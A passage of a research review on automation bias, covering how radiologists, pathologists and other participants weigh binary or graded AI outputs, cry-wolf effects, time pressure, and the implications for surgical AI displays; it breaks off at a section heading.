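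None of these volunteers was a surgeon, and Bartlett and McCarley's volunteers learned after every image whether they had been right, which surgeons seldom do. A ratio below 1 does not rule out automation bias, since a person who gives an aid too little weight on average can still make a serious mistake by following it. The ratio also rests on the assumption that the person examines the case as carefully with the aid as without it.

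### Why people might lean on a verdict

That last assumption often fails. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews studies of complacency, meaning insufficient checking of an automated system. Complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not eliminate it. Training and instructions do not prevent automation bias, which overlaps with complacency. In the signal detection model, a complacent person gathers less evidence, so d′ itself falls.

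An experiment in Meyer and Kuchar's review fits this account. Participants listened for a sound while a visual cue indicated when it was likely. When the cue was highly valid, they seemed to pay less attention to the sound, although the sound was still the better evidence. Surgery is manual work that demands attention, so this explanation applies to it more readily than the others do, though the listeners' task was far simpler than a dissection.

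Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first figure one meets, has less support. If it were at work, a verdict would influence people more when they saw it before looking for themselves. Bartlett and McCarley cite evidence that people depend on an aid to a similar degree in either order, and their own volunteers gave the aid's answer too little weight even though they saw it first. *Modeling Responses to Alarm Systems* (2022) found that people needed less evidence to agree with an alarm system than to disagree with it. This is also the best strategy under the signal detection model, so the finding could reflect either anchoring or good judgement. A one-word label also has no figure to anchor on, so anchoring in the operating room, if it matters, is more likely with displays such as "Sella: 92%".

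Meyer and Kuchar describe two experiments that count against the idea that people follow a verdict to save effort. Participants sorted images of intact and faulty items with the help of cues. Lower contrast made the sorting more laborious, but participants did not respond to the cues any more strongly, as they should have if they were saving effort. However, squinting at a faint image for a few seconds takes little effort compared with stopping an operation to inspect a duct again.

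People may defer to a system because it has usually been right. Some deference is reasonable, and participants do respond more to valid aids than to poor ones. In the dot experiments, overall performance came closest to that of a person who defers to a 93-percent-reliable aid 93 percent of the time. But the volunteers' cut-offs did not fit that rule, so they were probably not following it. A good record also can't explain why people respond to a warning light that carries no information. Wiczorek and Manzey, in *Is Operators' Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?*, note that recent research had failed to confirm that trust links an alarm's reliability to people's response to it.

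Deferring to an AI's verdict would be particularly dangerous in surgery, because a surgeon who has seen the system be right in hundreds of operations has had little practice in noticing when it is wrong.

### False alarms and misplaced silence

Frequent false alarms push people the other way, toward responding slowly or not at all, even to true alarms. Psychologists call this the cry wolf effect. It seems to depend on the positive predictive value, the share of positive labels that are correct. Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk write in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* that people tend to respond more slowly to alarms that are right less than half the time, and sometimes ignore them completely. Medical alarms easily fall below that level when disease is rare. In the FDA's data, 8 percent of the margins that a yes-or-no version of Claire would label "suspicious"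 at the 0.75 setting had cancer.

Acting when an alarm sounds and holding back while it is silent are separate habits. Human-factors researchers call the first "compliance" and the second "reliance", though "reliance on silence" is clearer because "reliance" also has a wider meaning. In *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler tested how independent the two habits are. Their study and others found that missed events reduce only people's reliance on silence, while false alarms reduce both habits.

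The two outputs of one device can call for very different weights. With the hypothetical Claire label at 0.75, "suspicious" warrants a shift of only 0.16 in ln β and "not suspicious" a shift of 0.76, so a surgeon should barely react to the first but take the second fairly seriously. At 0.925, "suspicious" warrants the larger shift, 0.40 compared with 0.24 for "not suspicious". A surgeon who learned to use the device at one setting would therefore give both labels the wrong weight at the other.

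A remedy for one habit may therefore do nothing for the other, or make it worse. Showing surgeons exactly what triggered each mark helps those who cut wherever a mark appears, because they can then reject the false ones. It doesn't help surgeons who trust the absence of a mark too much, because a missed cancer has no mark to inspect. They need either a reason to keep examining unmarked tissue, such as a warning that the scan was poor, or a lower threshold for marking tissue, which misses fewer cancers.

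If surgeons ignore marks because most are false, raising the threshold may help, but it also makes the absence of a mark less reassuring. With a weak model, most marks may still be false at the higher threshold. Raising the Claire label's threshold from 0.75 to 0.925 would increase its positive predictive value only from 8 to 9 percent.

### Two-state alarms against graded ones

Showing more than two states might ease this conflict. In 1988, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed "likelihood alarms", which indicate how probable an event is. Their participants had a tracking task and also had to judge whether four numbers on a display came from a "signal" or a "no-signal" condition. A simulated monitoring system alerted them to the likelihood of a signal. The study had only four participants, but the graded alerts helped them divide their attention between the tasks and did not necessarily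 add to their load.

Berlin researchers later ran larger experiments in a simulated chemical plant. Participants calculated and ordered supplies while an automatic system checked containers of the finished product, and decided whether to "repair" each container. In Wiczorek and Manzey's 2014 experiment, 43 percent of the alarms from a two-state system were correct, and participants acted on about 70 percent of them. A graded system split the same alerts into alarms, which were correct 88 percent of the time, and warnings, which were correct 29 percent of the time. Participants acted on 99 percent of these alarms and 31 percent of the warnings. With the graded system, they made fewer wrong decisions and got more of the ordering done.

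Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk then added a system with a fourth stage and tested all three systems on 44 students. The alert was the students' only information about a container's condition.

| System | Alert | Times shown per 100 containers | Share correct | Times participants acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-state | Alarm | 68 | 43% | 38 |
| Three-stage | Alarm | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| Three-stage | Warning | 52 | 29% | 12 |
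| Four-stage | Alarm | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| Four-stage | Amber warning | 18 | 50% | 12 |
| Four-stage | Yellow warning | 34 | 18% | 1 |

Participants made the most wrong decisions when the system had two output states and the fewest when it had four. The graded systems reduced needless repairs but not missed faults, which are usually more dangerous.

The scoring puts the cry wolf effect in an odd light. Both kinds of error cost two points, so the best policy was to act only on alerts that were correct more than half the time. Participants with the two-state system should have ignored every alarm, for 29 errors per 100 containers in response to alerts. They acted on more than half of the alarms, which implies about 35. By the standard of the signal detection model they were complying too much, although the usual description would be that they had begun to ignore the alarm. (A surgeon who cared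 more about missed cancers than about needless slices would have reason to act on a 43 percent alarm.)

The best policy gives 17 errors with either three or four stages, because acting on an alert that is right half the time leads to as many errors as ignoring it. The fourth stage added no useful information under these rules, yet people did better with it. Wiczorek and colleagues suspected that participants had reduced the four stages to two by treating yellow like green and the other two colours as alarms.

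*Do we really need more stages?*, from the same Berlin group, tested that suspicion by adding a two-state alarm with a higher threshold. Participants using this alarm discriminated best and missed the fewest faults. The alarm itself missed more faults than the others did, but people followed it almost every time, which more than made up for those misses. In this setting, then, the harm came largely from a badly placed threshold, and a better threshold helped more than extra stages.

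Other experiments found no advantage for grades. Bartlett and McCarley cite *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, in which Wickens and Colcombe tested student pilots. In Bartlett and McCarley's own dot experiments, volunteers who saw a number for the strength of the aid's evidence did no better than those who saw only "orange" or "blue". The number might not have helped because volunteers were told only that a higher one meant the aid was more likely to be correct. But when Bartlett and McCarley (2019) tried likelihood ratios, confidence ratings and verbal expressions of confidence in *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, performance hardly changed.

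The studies may conflict largely because their participants had different information. In the chemical plant study, people often had only the alert, and they could use its grade to decide whether to obey it. In the dot task, they had to weigh the grade against their own impression, which people evidently do badly. Surgeons also have their own impression to weigh against the AI's output.

In a version of the 2014 plant experiment closer to surgeons' situation, participants could check the container by opening a picture of it. Grades then no longer reduced wrong decisions. Participants with the two-state system checked 92 percent of its alarms, whereas those with the graded system checked only 37 percent of the strong alarms and completed more orders. The most plausible benefit of grades for surgeons is similarly that they help them decide when a second look is worth the time.

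### Time pressure

In theory, hurried people should follow a verdict more. With less time to look, a surgeon gathers less evidence and d′ falls. The warranted change in ln β stays the same, but the cut-off moves by that change divided by d′, so it moves further. If haste halved the person's d′ in Meyer and Kuchar's example, the two cut-offs should lie 3.3 apart instead of 1.6. A person using the aid perfectly would then act on 99 percent of false alerts, up from 79 percent. Complacency should add to the effect, because a hurried person has less attention to spare for checking.

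Experiments disagree on whether time pressure makes people depend more on automation. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) cites one experiment in which dependence rose under time limits and another in which it fell. In the paper's own experiment, pathology staff under time pressure gave more weight to the AI's estimates but did not show automation bias more often. One possible reason for the disagreement is that taking in advice also takes time. A surgeon in a hurry might never press the foot pedal that brings up outlines like those in London, but would find a word in the main view much harder to ignore.

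Even a clear rise in agreement with the AI under time pressure would be ambiguous, because people who have seen less of the case should agree with it more. To identify overreliance, an experiment also has to measure how well the same people perform without the AI under the same deadline.

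## Radiology experiments with wrong AI advice

Researchers can compare how people perform with and without AI much more easily in radiology than in surgery. They can collect old images with diagnoses that later tests confirmed, show them to the same people twice, and decide in advance where the AI will be wrong. The participants in these experiments were radiologists, trainees or students, not surgeons. Most of them had no deadline, so they could check the AI more easily than a surgeon can.

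### A wrong category on a scale

Radiologists report mammograms on a standard scale called BI-RADS, the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System. Category 1 means a normal result and category 2 a benign finding, and after either one the patient normally returns to routine screening. Category 3 means "probably benign" and usually leads to another scan within months. Category 4 means suspicious and category 5 means very likely to be cancer, and both usually lead to a biopsy. Confusing categories 3 and 4 therefore matters more to the patient than confusing categories 1 and 2.

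In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assign BI-RADS categories to 50 mammograms, each with a category suggested by a purported AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The group sizes and average experience in the table come from Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*.

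| Group | Radiologists | Experience with mammograms | Correct after a right suggestion | Correct after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 130 months | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The AI suggested one category from a scale, so the experiment tested a single verdict but not a yes-or-no output. The radiologists may also have seen more than the verdict, since screenshots in RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* show a heatmap they could switch on and off.

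Nobody read the mammograms without AI, so the fall in accuracy from 82 to 45.5 percent among the most experienced radiologists does not measure the harm done by wrong advice. If those five radiologists would have been right 65 percent of the time on their own, for example, the right suggestions raised their accuracy by 17 points and the wrong ones lowered it by about 20. The 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions may also have been harder than the rest.

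It is not even clear that the inexperienced group relied on the AI too much. Anyone who copied every suggestion in the second set would have been right 70 percent of the time. At the rates in the table, the very experienced radiologists were right about 71 percent of the time and the inexperienced ones about 62 percent. The inexperienced radiologists lost more by rejecting right suggestions than they gained by rejecting wrong ones, so they would have scored higher by deferring completely. They did overestimate the system, rating its accuracy at a median of nine out of ten, but they rated their own skill at two out of ten. (This calculation treats every wrong category as equally bad, which a patient would not.)

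The design probably made the wrong suggestions more persuasive than a steady error rate would have. Ten correct answers in a row gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, which was then wrong 30 percent of the time. But something similar could happen in a hospital. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes an editorial in which the radiologist Paola Clauser warns that even experienced radiologists who are used to a good system might overlook a change in its performance after a software update.

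### "Normal" or "Abnormal"

Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, tested a strictly binary output and included readings without AI. Six radiologists looked at the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. Half of the patients had lung cancer. In three of the sessions, the word "Normal" or "Abnormal" appeared in the corner of each image, and an experimenter also read it aloud. The radiologists thought they were evaluating several AI programs, but one of the researchers had chosen all the labels. The researcher labeled four patients with cancer "Normal" and eight healthy patients "Abnormal".

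| Session | Cancers missed, of those wrongly labelled "Normal" | Needless follow-up, of healthy patients wrongly labelled "Abnormal" |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| Label kept in the patient's record | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| Label deleted afterwards | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| Label kept, with a box around the suspicious area | 20.7% | 80.5% |

The radiologists almost never missed these four cancers without AI, but they missed between a fifth and a third of them when the word "Normal" appeared beside the same images. Correct labels made the radiologists more accurate.

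The radiologists had some reason to be swayed by the labels, which were correct for 41 of the 45 cancers and 37 of the 45 healthy patients, giving "Normal" a likelihood ratio of about 0.11. A radiologist who was 90 percent sure of cancer should have dropped to about 49 percent after seeing that label, assuming that the label and the radiologist's own reading were independent evidence. But a 49 percent chance of lung cancer is still ample reason for a CT scan, so most of the extra misses look like overreliance, unless the radiologists had been much less sure than their answers without AI suggest.

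A radiologist who overrules an AI and turns out to be wrong may have to explain the disagreement later, perhaps in court. Comparing kept and deleted labels tests whether this pressure affects radiologists' decisions, apart from the label's value as evidence. When the radiologists believed that the label would stay in the record, they ordered needless follow-up for 86.0 percent of the false alarms, compared with 80.5 percent when they believed that the researchers would delete it. They also missed more cancers when they believed the label would be kept, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Both differences were modest, though no one in the experiment faced a real lawsuit. Hospitals that store operating video together with an AI's output may put surgeons in a similar position, but Bernstein and colleagues did not test that.

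Each percentage for missed cancers comes from only 20 readings by five radiologists. The researchers had excluded a sixth who saw through the cover story. The session without AI always came first and the one with boxes always came last. Practice might therefore explain some of the apparent benefit of the boxes, but it cannot easily explain why the radiologists missed more cancers in the later sessions than in the first.

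### Mistakes that a real system made

Planted errors reflect a researcher's idea of a plausible mistake, which may differ from the mistakes software makes. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) used real errors in *Automation bias in action*. Ten readers from the National Health Service's breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read the same 60 mammograms twice, first without AI and six weeks later with a commercial system. The system marked suspicious regions and gave each a score out of 100. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the system had missed and 14 healthy women for whom it had raised a false alarm.

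For cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71 percent without AI to 39 percent with it, a clear example of an omission error. But for the AI's false alarms, their specificity rose from 21 to 39 percent, when it should have fallen if they had simply followed the AI.

The most likely explanation is that the AI made readers less willing to recall women for further tests, regardless of what it marked. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked something suspicious when working alone. With AI, only two did, even though the AI had marked three spots, two with a score of 35 percent and one with 10 percent. Readers may have found these low scores reassuring. A yes-or-no display with the same threshold would have shown three warnings without scores, and nobody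 knows whether readers would have dismissed those as readily.

Taib and colleagues also tracked the readers' eyes. When the AI missed a cancer, readers fixed their gaze on 0.44 points per second, compared with 0.47 when they read the same cases unaided. This 6 percent reduction looks like complacency but seems too small to explain the loss of almost half the detected cancers. Readers may have looked at many of the lesions and then discounted them because the AI had not marked them.

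As in the chest X-ray experiment, the unaided session came first. The readers had little experience with this AI system, and all the results come from one vendor's product. With more experience, the readers might have learned the software's weaknesses and done better, though they might also have come to trust it more.

### Radiologists who saw the probabilities

A much larger experiment, in which radiologists saw the AI's scores, gives reason to doubt that the trouble comes mainly from reducing a score to a yes-or-no answer. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues tested 227 professional radiologists on chest X-rays for their working paper *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023, revised November 2025). The AI gave a probability for each disease. Before starting, the radiologists saw its output for 50 example patients, learned how accurate it was and had to pass a comprehension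 test.

Agarwal and colleagues showed radiologists an X-ray alone, with the AI's probabilities, with the patient's clinical history (symptoms, vital signs and laboratory results), or with both. The radiologists then stated a probability for each disease and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. Most saw each patient only once, but 33 judged the same 60 patients under all four conditions, in sessions at least two weeks apart, and another 35 judged 50 patients first without and then with AI. In these two groups, each radiologist's opinion of a patient could be compared with and without the AI's probabilities.

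The AI, which used only the X-ray, was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists. Seeing its probabilities narrowed the average gap between their estimates and the AI's by 18 percent, but didn't make them more accurate on average. The clinical history reduced their average error by 4 percent, so radiologists can evidently use additional information when it comes in a familiar form.

The AI's average effect combined gains in some cases with losses in others. The AI helped when it was confident that a disease was absent, or when the radiologist was unsure. It did harm when it gave a mid-range probability, or when the radiologist was already confident, and usually right, that the disease was absent. More information never hurts an ideal decision-maker on average, so the radiologists must have combined the evidence badly.

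Agarwal and colleagues distinguished two ways of doing so, using a formula close to the one in signal detection theory:

log odds (with AI) = b × log LR (AI) + d × log odds (alone)

Here LR is the likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction, and b and d are the weights the radiologist gives to the AI and to their own reading. Someone who combines the evidence perfectly has b = d = 1. If b is smaller than d, the radiologist underweights the AI, which Agarwal and colleagues call "automation neglect". They estimated b at 0.26 and d at 0.87. By this measure the radiologists showed the opposite of automation bias, and they weighted the AI even less than the volunteers did in the laboratory experiments with coloured dots.

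The other mistake is putting the wrong likelihood ratio into the formula. The AI and the radiologist look at the same X-ray, so their evidence overlaps, and the correct ratio is the one for X-rays that the radiologist would judge the same way as this one. A radiologist who treats the AI's evidence as independent of their own uses the ratio for all patients instead. Agarwal and colleagues call this "signal dependence neglect".

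Treating the AI's prediction as independent of the radiologist's own judgment can push an estimate in the wrong direction. In an invented example, 20 percent of patients have a disease, and the AI gives one patient a probability of 30 percent. Taken by itself, that prediction multiplies the odds of disease by 1.7. A radiologist who had put the chance at 60 percent, and who treats the AI as independent, will raise it to 72 percent. But if the AI usually gives about 70 percent to X-rays that look this bad to a radiologist, 30 percent is lower than expected, and the radiologist's estimate should fall. Giving the AI only a quarter of its weight reduces the error, but the estimate still rises, to 63 percent.

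A radiologist who merely underweights the AI adjusts their opinion in the right direction but not far enough, so the AI may help less than it could but cannot reduce accuracy on average. Of the two mistakes, only ignoring the overlap can explain why accuracy fell for some kinds of case. To test this, Agarwal and colleagues first estimated how likely each disease was given both the radiologist's unaided opinion and the AI's prediction. They then compared versions of the formula with and without the overlap, and the version in which radiologists ignore it fitted their behaviour far better.

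They also sorted the assessments by what the theory predicted. In a quarter of them, it predicted that a radiologist who neglected the overlap would still benefit from the AI, and the average error fell by 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. In about a fifth, it predicted that the radiologist would move in the wrong direction, and the error rose by 0.04. In the remaining half or so, it allowed either result, and the error rose by 0.03. Weighted by frequency, these changes add up to almost zero, so the AI brought no average gain.

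This suggests that yes-or-no outputs are not the whole problem. The radiologists saw the AI's probabilities and still failed to benefit from a system that was better than most of them. Surgeons who saw a video model's probabilities could make the same mistake about how much the model's information overlaps with their own. However, Agarwal and colleagues had no group that saw only a yes-or-no label, so their results cannot show that a label would have done as well. The harm came largely from middling probabilities, which a yes-or-no display would have turned into confident-looking answers.

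Some of the radiologists in the experiment could earn a 120-dollar bonus for accuracy, and this made no significant difference to the effects of the AI. That makes it less likely that the results came from people taking less care because no patient was at stake, a common objection to such experiments. But a bonus is a weak substitute for responsibility for a patient. A more serious weakness is that accuracy was measured against the average opinion of five chest radiologists, although the main results held under several other definitions of the correct answer.

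### Which advice was wrong?

Researchers can measure overreliance on wrong advice only after deciding which advice was wrong. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, show how much can depend on that decision. Their participants were 51 Hungarian high-school students with no medical training, so the results do not carry over to clinicians, but studies of clinicians face the same difficulty with scoring.

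The students judged whether 50 knee X-rays showed osteoarthritis, once without AI and once with it, at least 28 days apart and in random order. In the AI session, they first gave their own answer, then saw the AI's yes-or-no prediction with a confidence figure and a heatmap, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right about 35 of the 50 images, according to the labels in the public database they came from. It raised the students' accuracy, measured by the same labels, from 60.4 to 65.3 percent.

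A panel of one radiologist and two trainees then graded the same 50 images without seeing the labels, and judged 23 of them too doubtful to call. On the other 27, the students' accuracy rose only from 78.4 to 80.8 percent with AI, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the original improvement came from the doubtful images, where the AI had steered students towards the database's answer.

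The measured rate of overreliance also changed, with students wrongly siding with the AI in 15.6 percent of their decisions according to the database's labels, but in 7.8 percent according to the panel's grades with the doubtful images excluded. The type of error depended on the scoring as well. Students accepted false alarms in 247 of the 354 instances of overreliance if the doubtful knees count as healthy, and accepted misses in all 533 if they count as diseased. The panel's members often disagreed with one another, so there is no reason to assume that their grades are right and the database's are wrong.

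This problem hardly affects the experiments on missed cancers, because Bernstein and colleagues used cancers confirmed by biopsy, and Taib and colleagues relied on pathology or three years of follow-up. It is more likely in experiments that score BI-RADS categories, which are judgements, so two competent radiologists may choose neighbouring ones. It is even more likely with surgical systems like GoNoGoNet, because expert opinion is the only standard, and an experimenter may count a surgeon's sound disagreement with the AI as an error.

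### How strong the effect is

Wrong advice changes a substantial share of decisions, but the size of the effect varies greatly between experiments. The losses on missed cancers were 18 to 30 percentage points in the chest X-ray experiment and 32 points among the British screening readers. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025) reports a much smaller loss. Participants who saw a heatmap and a binary decision after giving their own answer lost 4.8 points of accuracy when the AI was wrong and gained 13.4 points when it was right. At those rates, an AI would improve average accuracy if it was right more than about 26 percent of the time. Among students, who lost 9.6 points and gained 13.0, it would have to be right more than about 42 percent of the time.

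Answering first may have protected these participants, but an experiment in Milan suggests the protection is weak. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, Filippo Pesapane and colleagues had six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms and secretly shifted 30 percent of the AI's suggestions by one BI-RADS-like category. Radiologists who saw a wrong suggestion before deciding went along with it in 36 percent of cases, and those who had already decided changed their answer to match it in 34 percent. The 36 percent probably includes some mistakes they would have made anyway, because neighbouring categories are easy to confuse. The 34 percent is more worrying because those radiologists had the right answer before they changed it.

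Radiologists can often err when AI advice is wrong and still benefit greatly from AI overall, because a good system is seldom wrong. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews the MASAI trial, which randomly assigned almost 106,000 Swedish women to mammogram reading with AI support or to standard reading by two radiologists. Radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and had 44 percent less reading to do. Sánchez argues that small or limited studies suggest wrong AI advice causes harm, but are too weak to establish how large the effect is in practice. That seems right, because the experiments contain far more AI errors than would occur in a hospital. They can show what happens after an error, but not how often errors harm patients.

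### Experience

Experience generally helped radiologists resist wrong advice. Two further experiments grouped participants by training. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists looked for aneurysms (weak bulges in an artery wall) on 20 brain scans. Half of the scans included a false alarm that a commercial system had actually produced. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026), 20 trainees read descriptions of invented breast cases, each with an AI estimate of the cancer risk as a percentage. The wrong estimates were off by 33 to 80 percentage points.

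| Experiment | Measure | Least experienced | Most experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| AuntMinnieEurope (Milan) | Wrong category followed when shown first | 42% | 30% |
| Kim and colleagues | Sites of false alarms rated "certainly" free of an aneurysm, without AI and with it | 63%, then 23% | 63%, then 63% |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | Correct management with a right estimate and with a wrong one | 77%, then 45% | 91%, then 89% |

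The last row shows that a percentage can mislead novices about as badly as a category can. It probably makes the senior trainees look better than they should, because an estimate that is off by 40 points is easier to notice than a suggestion that is off by one category. The groups are also very small, with only two radiologists in the most experienced group in Milan and three in the aneurysm experiment.

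The people most misled by wrong advice sometimes also gained the most from right advice. The least experienced readers in the aneurysm experiment found every aneurysm with AI and 69 percent without it. Inexperienced surgeons may also benefit most, since only the trainees clearly improved with the AI overlay in the pituitary simulator. Keeping novices away from AI would protect them from its errors but would also remove most of its benefit.

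### Missed disease and false alarms

Experience seems to protect readers better against an AI's false alarms than against its misses. The very experienced readers in the aneurysm experiment dismissed the AI's false marks, but the British screening readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, still overlooked cancers that the AI had not marked. An expert can recognise a harmless loop of artery under a mark, but that skill doesn't help where the AI has marked nothing. How easily readers reject a false mark also depends on what it covers. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* reports that second readers corrected 63 percent of the AI's false alarms about benign macrocalcifications (coarse calcium deposits) but only 21 percent of those about benign masses.

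The pattern has exceptions. Wrong "Abnormal" labels swayed radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment about as strongly as wrong "Normal" ones, and the inexperienced radiologists in the BI-RADS experiment were especially prone to follow suggestions that were too high. Legal worries may add to the influence of positive findings. Two radiologists in the aneurysm experiment said they would feel compelled to follow up a positive AI finding even if they doubted it.

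Radiologists reading real patients' scans can also rely too little on AI. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Stockholm trial with about 55,000 women, an AI system worked as a third reader beside two radiologists. DOTmed reports that radiologists recalled only 4.6 percent of the women flagged by the AI alone, compared with 14.2 percent of those flagged by one radiologist alone, although the AI identified cancer at a higher rate. The researchers, quoted in AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, warned that this behaviour may reduce the benefit of AI in screening.

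Taib and colleagues recommend that manufacturers focus on avoiding missed cancers, because readers can dismiss false alarms. They also recommend doing this without adding marks, because more marks lengthen the reading. Median reading time was 25 seconds for mammograms with no marks and 34 seconds for those with four or more. With a given model, these aims conflict, because lowering the threshold to catch more cancers also adds marks. A surgeon would face the same trade-off with less time to spend on each mark, and might close the wound over a cancer that the system had failed to mark.

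## Pathology: experiments and a deployed yes-or-no system

Pathologists come closer than radiologists to the surgeon's situation because they sometimes have to answer during an operation. Laboratories normally fix tissue in formalin and embed it in paraffin wax, which takes a day or more. When a surgeon needs an answer sooner, the laboratory freezes a piece of tissue, then cuts and stains a thin slice, and a pathologist can usually report on it within about 20 minutes. The surgeon hears the result of this "frozen section" in a few words, such as "margin clear", so surgeons were acting on one-line results long before AI.

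The experiments and products below all use tissue prepared the slow way, and the people tested were pathologists and their colleagues, not surgeons.

### Estimating tumour cells with and without AI

Rosbach and colleagues ran one online experiment with 28 pathology experts and analysed it in three papers. The papers use the same participants and answers, so their findings do not independently confirm one another.

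The task was to estimate what percentage of the cells in an image were tumour cells. Laboratories need this figure because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too few tumour cells. For direct DNA sequencing, the minimum is 25 percent. Counting every cell would be more accurate, but it takes too long for routine work, so pathologists estimate the percentage by eye and often disagree.

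Of the 28 participants, 25 were pathologists and 15 had more than 15 years' experience. They judged 20 images of breast and bowel cancers without AI, then the same images with AI two weeks later. For half of the images in each round, a ten-second countdown ran at the top of the screen, and the image blurred after three-quarters of that time.

The AI's advice was a number, such as 61 percent. Beside it, the screen showed one cell the model confidently classed as tumour and one it confidently classed as normal. Participants could also switch on coloured dots marking every cell the model had detected. The researchers used a real model and planted no errors. The model was very accurate on about half of the images and often far off on the rest.

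| | No time limit | Ten-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average error alone (percentage points) | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error with AI | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Correct judgements overturned by wrong advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those overturned judgements | 19.4 | 27.8 |
| Weight given to the AI's estimate | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Weight given to the expert's own first estimate | 0.57 | 0.50 |

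The average error fell from about 14.4 points without AI to 12.0 with it. Practice may explain part of the improvement, because the round with AI always came second.

To measure automation bias, Rosbach and colleagues turned each estimate into a yes-or-no judgement of whether the sample reached 25 percent. In 67 of the 560 judgements made with AI, an expert switched from their earlier answer to the AI's. Of these switches, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 introduced one. The papers report those 38 mistakes, 7 percent of the 560 judgements, as the rate of automation bias.

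The AI brought the estimates closer to the truth on average, but the experts who changed their decisions because of it were wrong more often than right. The difference between 29 and 38 could easily be due to chance. Still, the result shows that better average accuracy does not guarantee better yes-or-no decisions, because moving an estimate from 24 to 26 percent hardly changes the average error but can reverse the decision.

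The chance that wrong advice will mislead an expert must be higher than 7 percent, because the 560 judgements include those in which the AI was on the correct side of the line. If it was on the wrong side in a fifth of them, for example, the 38 reversals would be about a third of the judgements in which it could have misled the pathologist. The 7 percent figure is therefore no reason to think that pathologists resist wrong advice better than the radiologists who missed cancers labelled "Normal".

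However, AI may not have caused all 38 reversals. These estimates vary a good deal, and some would have crossed the 25 percent line on a second look without any advice. The experiment had no group that repeated the task without AI, so the number is unknown.

### Time pressure

The countdown seemed to make wrong reversals worse, though not more frequent. The average error in those cases rose from 19.4 to 27.8 points, but each average comes from only 19 judgements that vary widely, so the difference could be due to chance. The evidence that hurried experts relied more on the AI is stronger because it draws on all 560 judgements.

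Rosbach and colleagues point out that pathologists normally feel time pressure from a backlog of cases rather than a time limit on each image. Frozen sections are an exception because a surgical team is waiting for the result. The ten-second countdown may therefore resemble frozen-section work more than routine work, although it is far shorter than any real deadline.

### Anchoring and false confirmation

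Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, examined how far the AI's number pulled the experts' estimates towards it. The weight of a piece of advice is the distance a person moves towards it, divided by the distance they could have moved:

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

An expert who first answered 20 percent, saw the AI's 60 percent and settled on 40 percent gave the advice a weight of 0.5. Across all images, the final estimates were close to 0.55 times the expert's first estimate plus 0.44 times the AI's. Rosbach and colleagues describe this as a moderate anchoring effect. They also cite the view that a rational person should give independent, well-meant advice a weight of about 0.5, so the effect is not obviously excessive. People typically give such advice a weight of about 0.3.

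More worryingly, the experts gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.30 even when it was further from the truth than their own, compared with 0.74 when it was closer. They seem to have discounted bad advice without managing to ignore it. But simply estimating again could account for part of this pattern. An expert whose first estimate was much too high would probably have come closer to the truth the second time anyway, and so closer to an AI estimate that was roughly right.

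Wrong advice from a system can also do harm by resembling an expert's own mistake and reassuring them, an effect called "false confirmation". *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) examined judgements that were wrong both before and after the AI's advice. It compared 78 cases in which the AI had made a similar mistake with 139 in which its estimate was more than 15 points from the expert's. On a scale from 1 to 5, the experts' confidence averaged 3.87 when the AI's mistake was similar to theirs and 3.24 when it differed.

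The AI's estimate also appeared to carry more weight when the two estimates were similar (0.60, compared with 0.43). This is weaker evidence than the confidence ratings, because it is hard to tell which of two close estimates a final answer follows.

The link between agreement and acceptance weakened under time pressure, which Rosbach and colleagues had not expected. They suggest that hurried experts accepted the AI's estimates whether or not they agreed with them, which fits the finding that experts gave the AI more weight under the countdown. If so, false confirmation was no less dangerous under time pressure, but experts also more often accepted wrong estimates that they disagreed with.

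Surgical video models trained on surgeons' markings could also cause false confirmation. Counting overturned judgements would not detect this, because the surgeon's first judgement was already wrong.

### Experience, and advice in the form of a number

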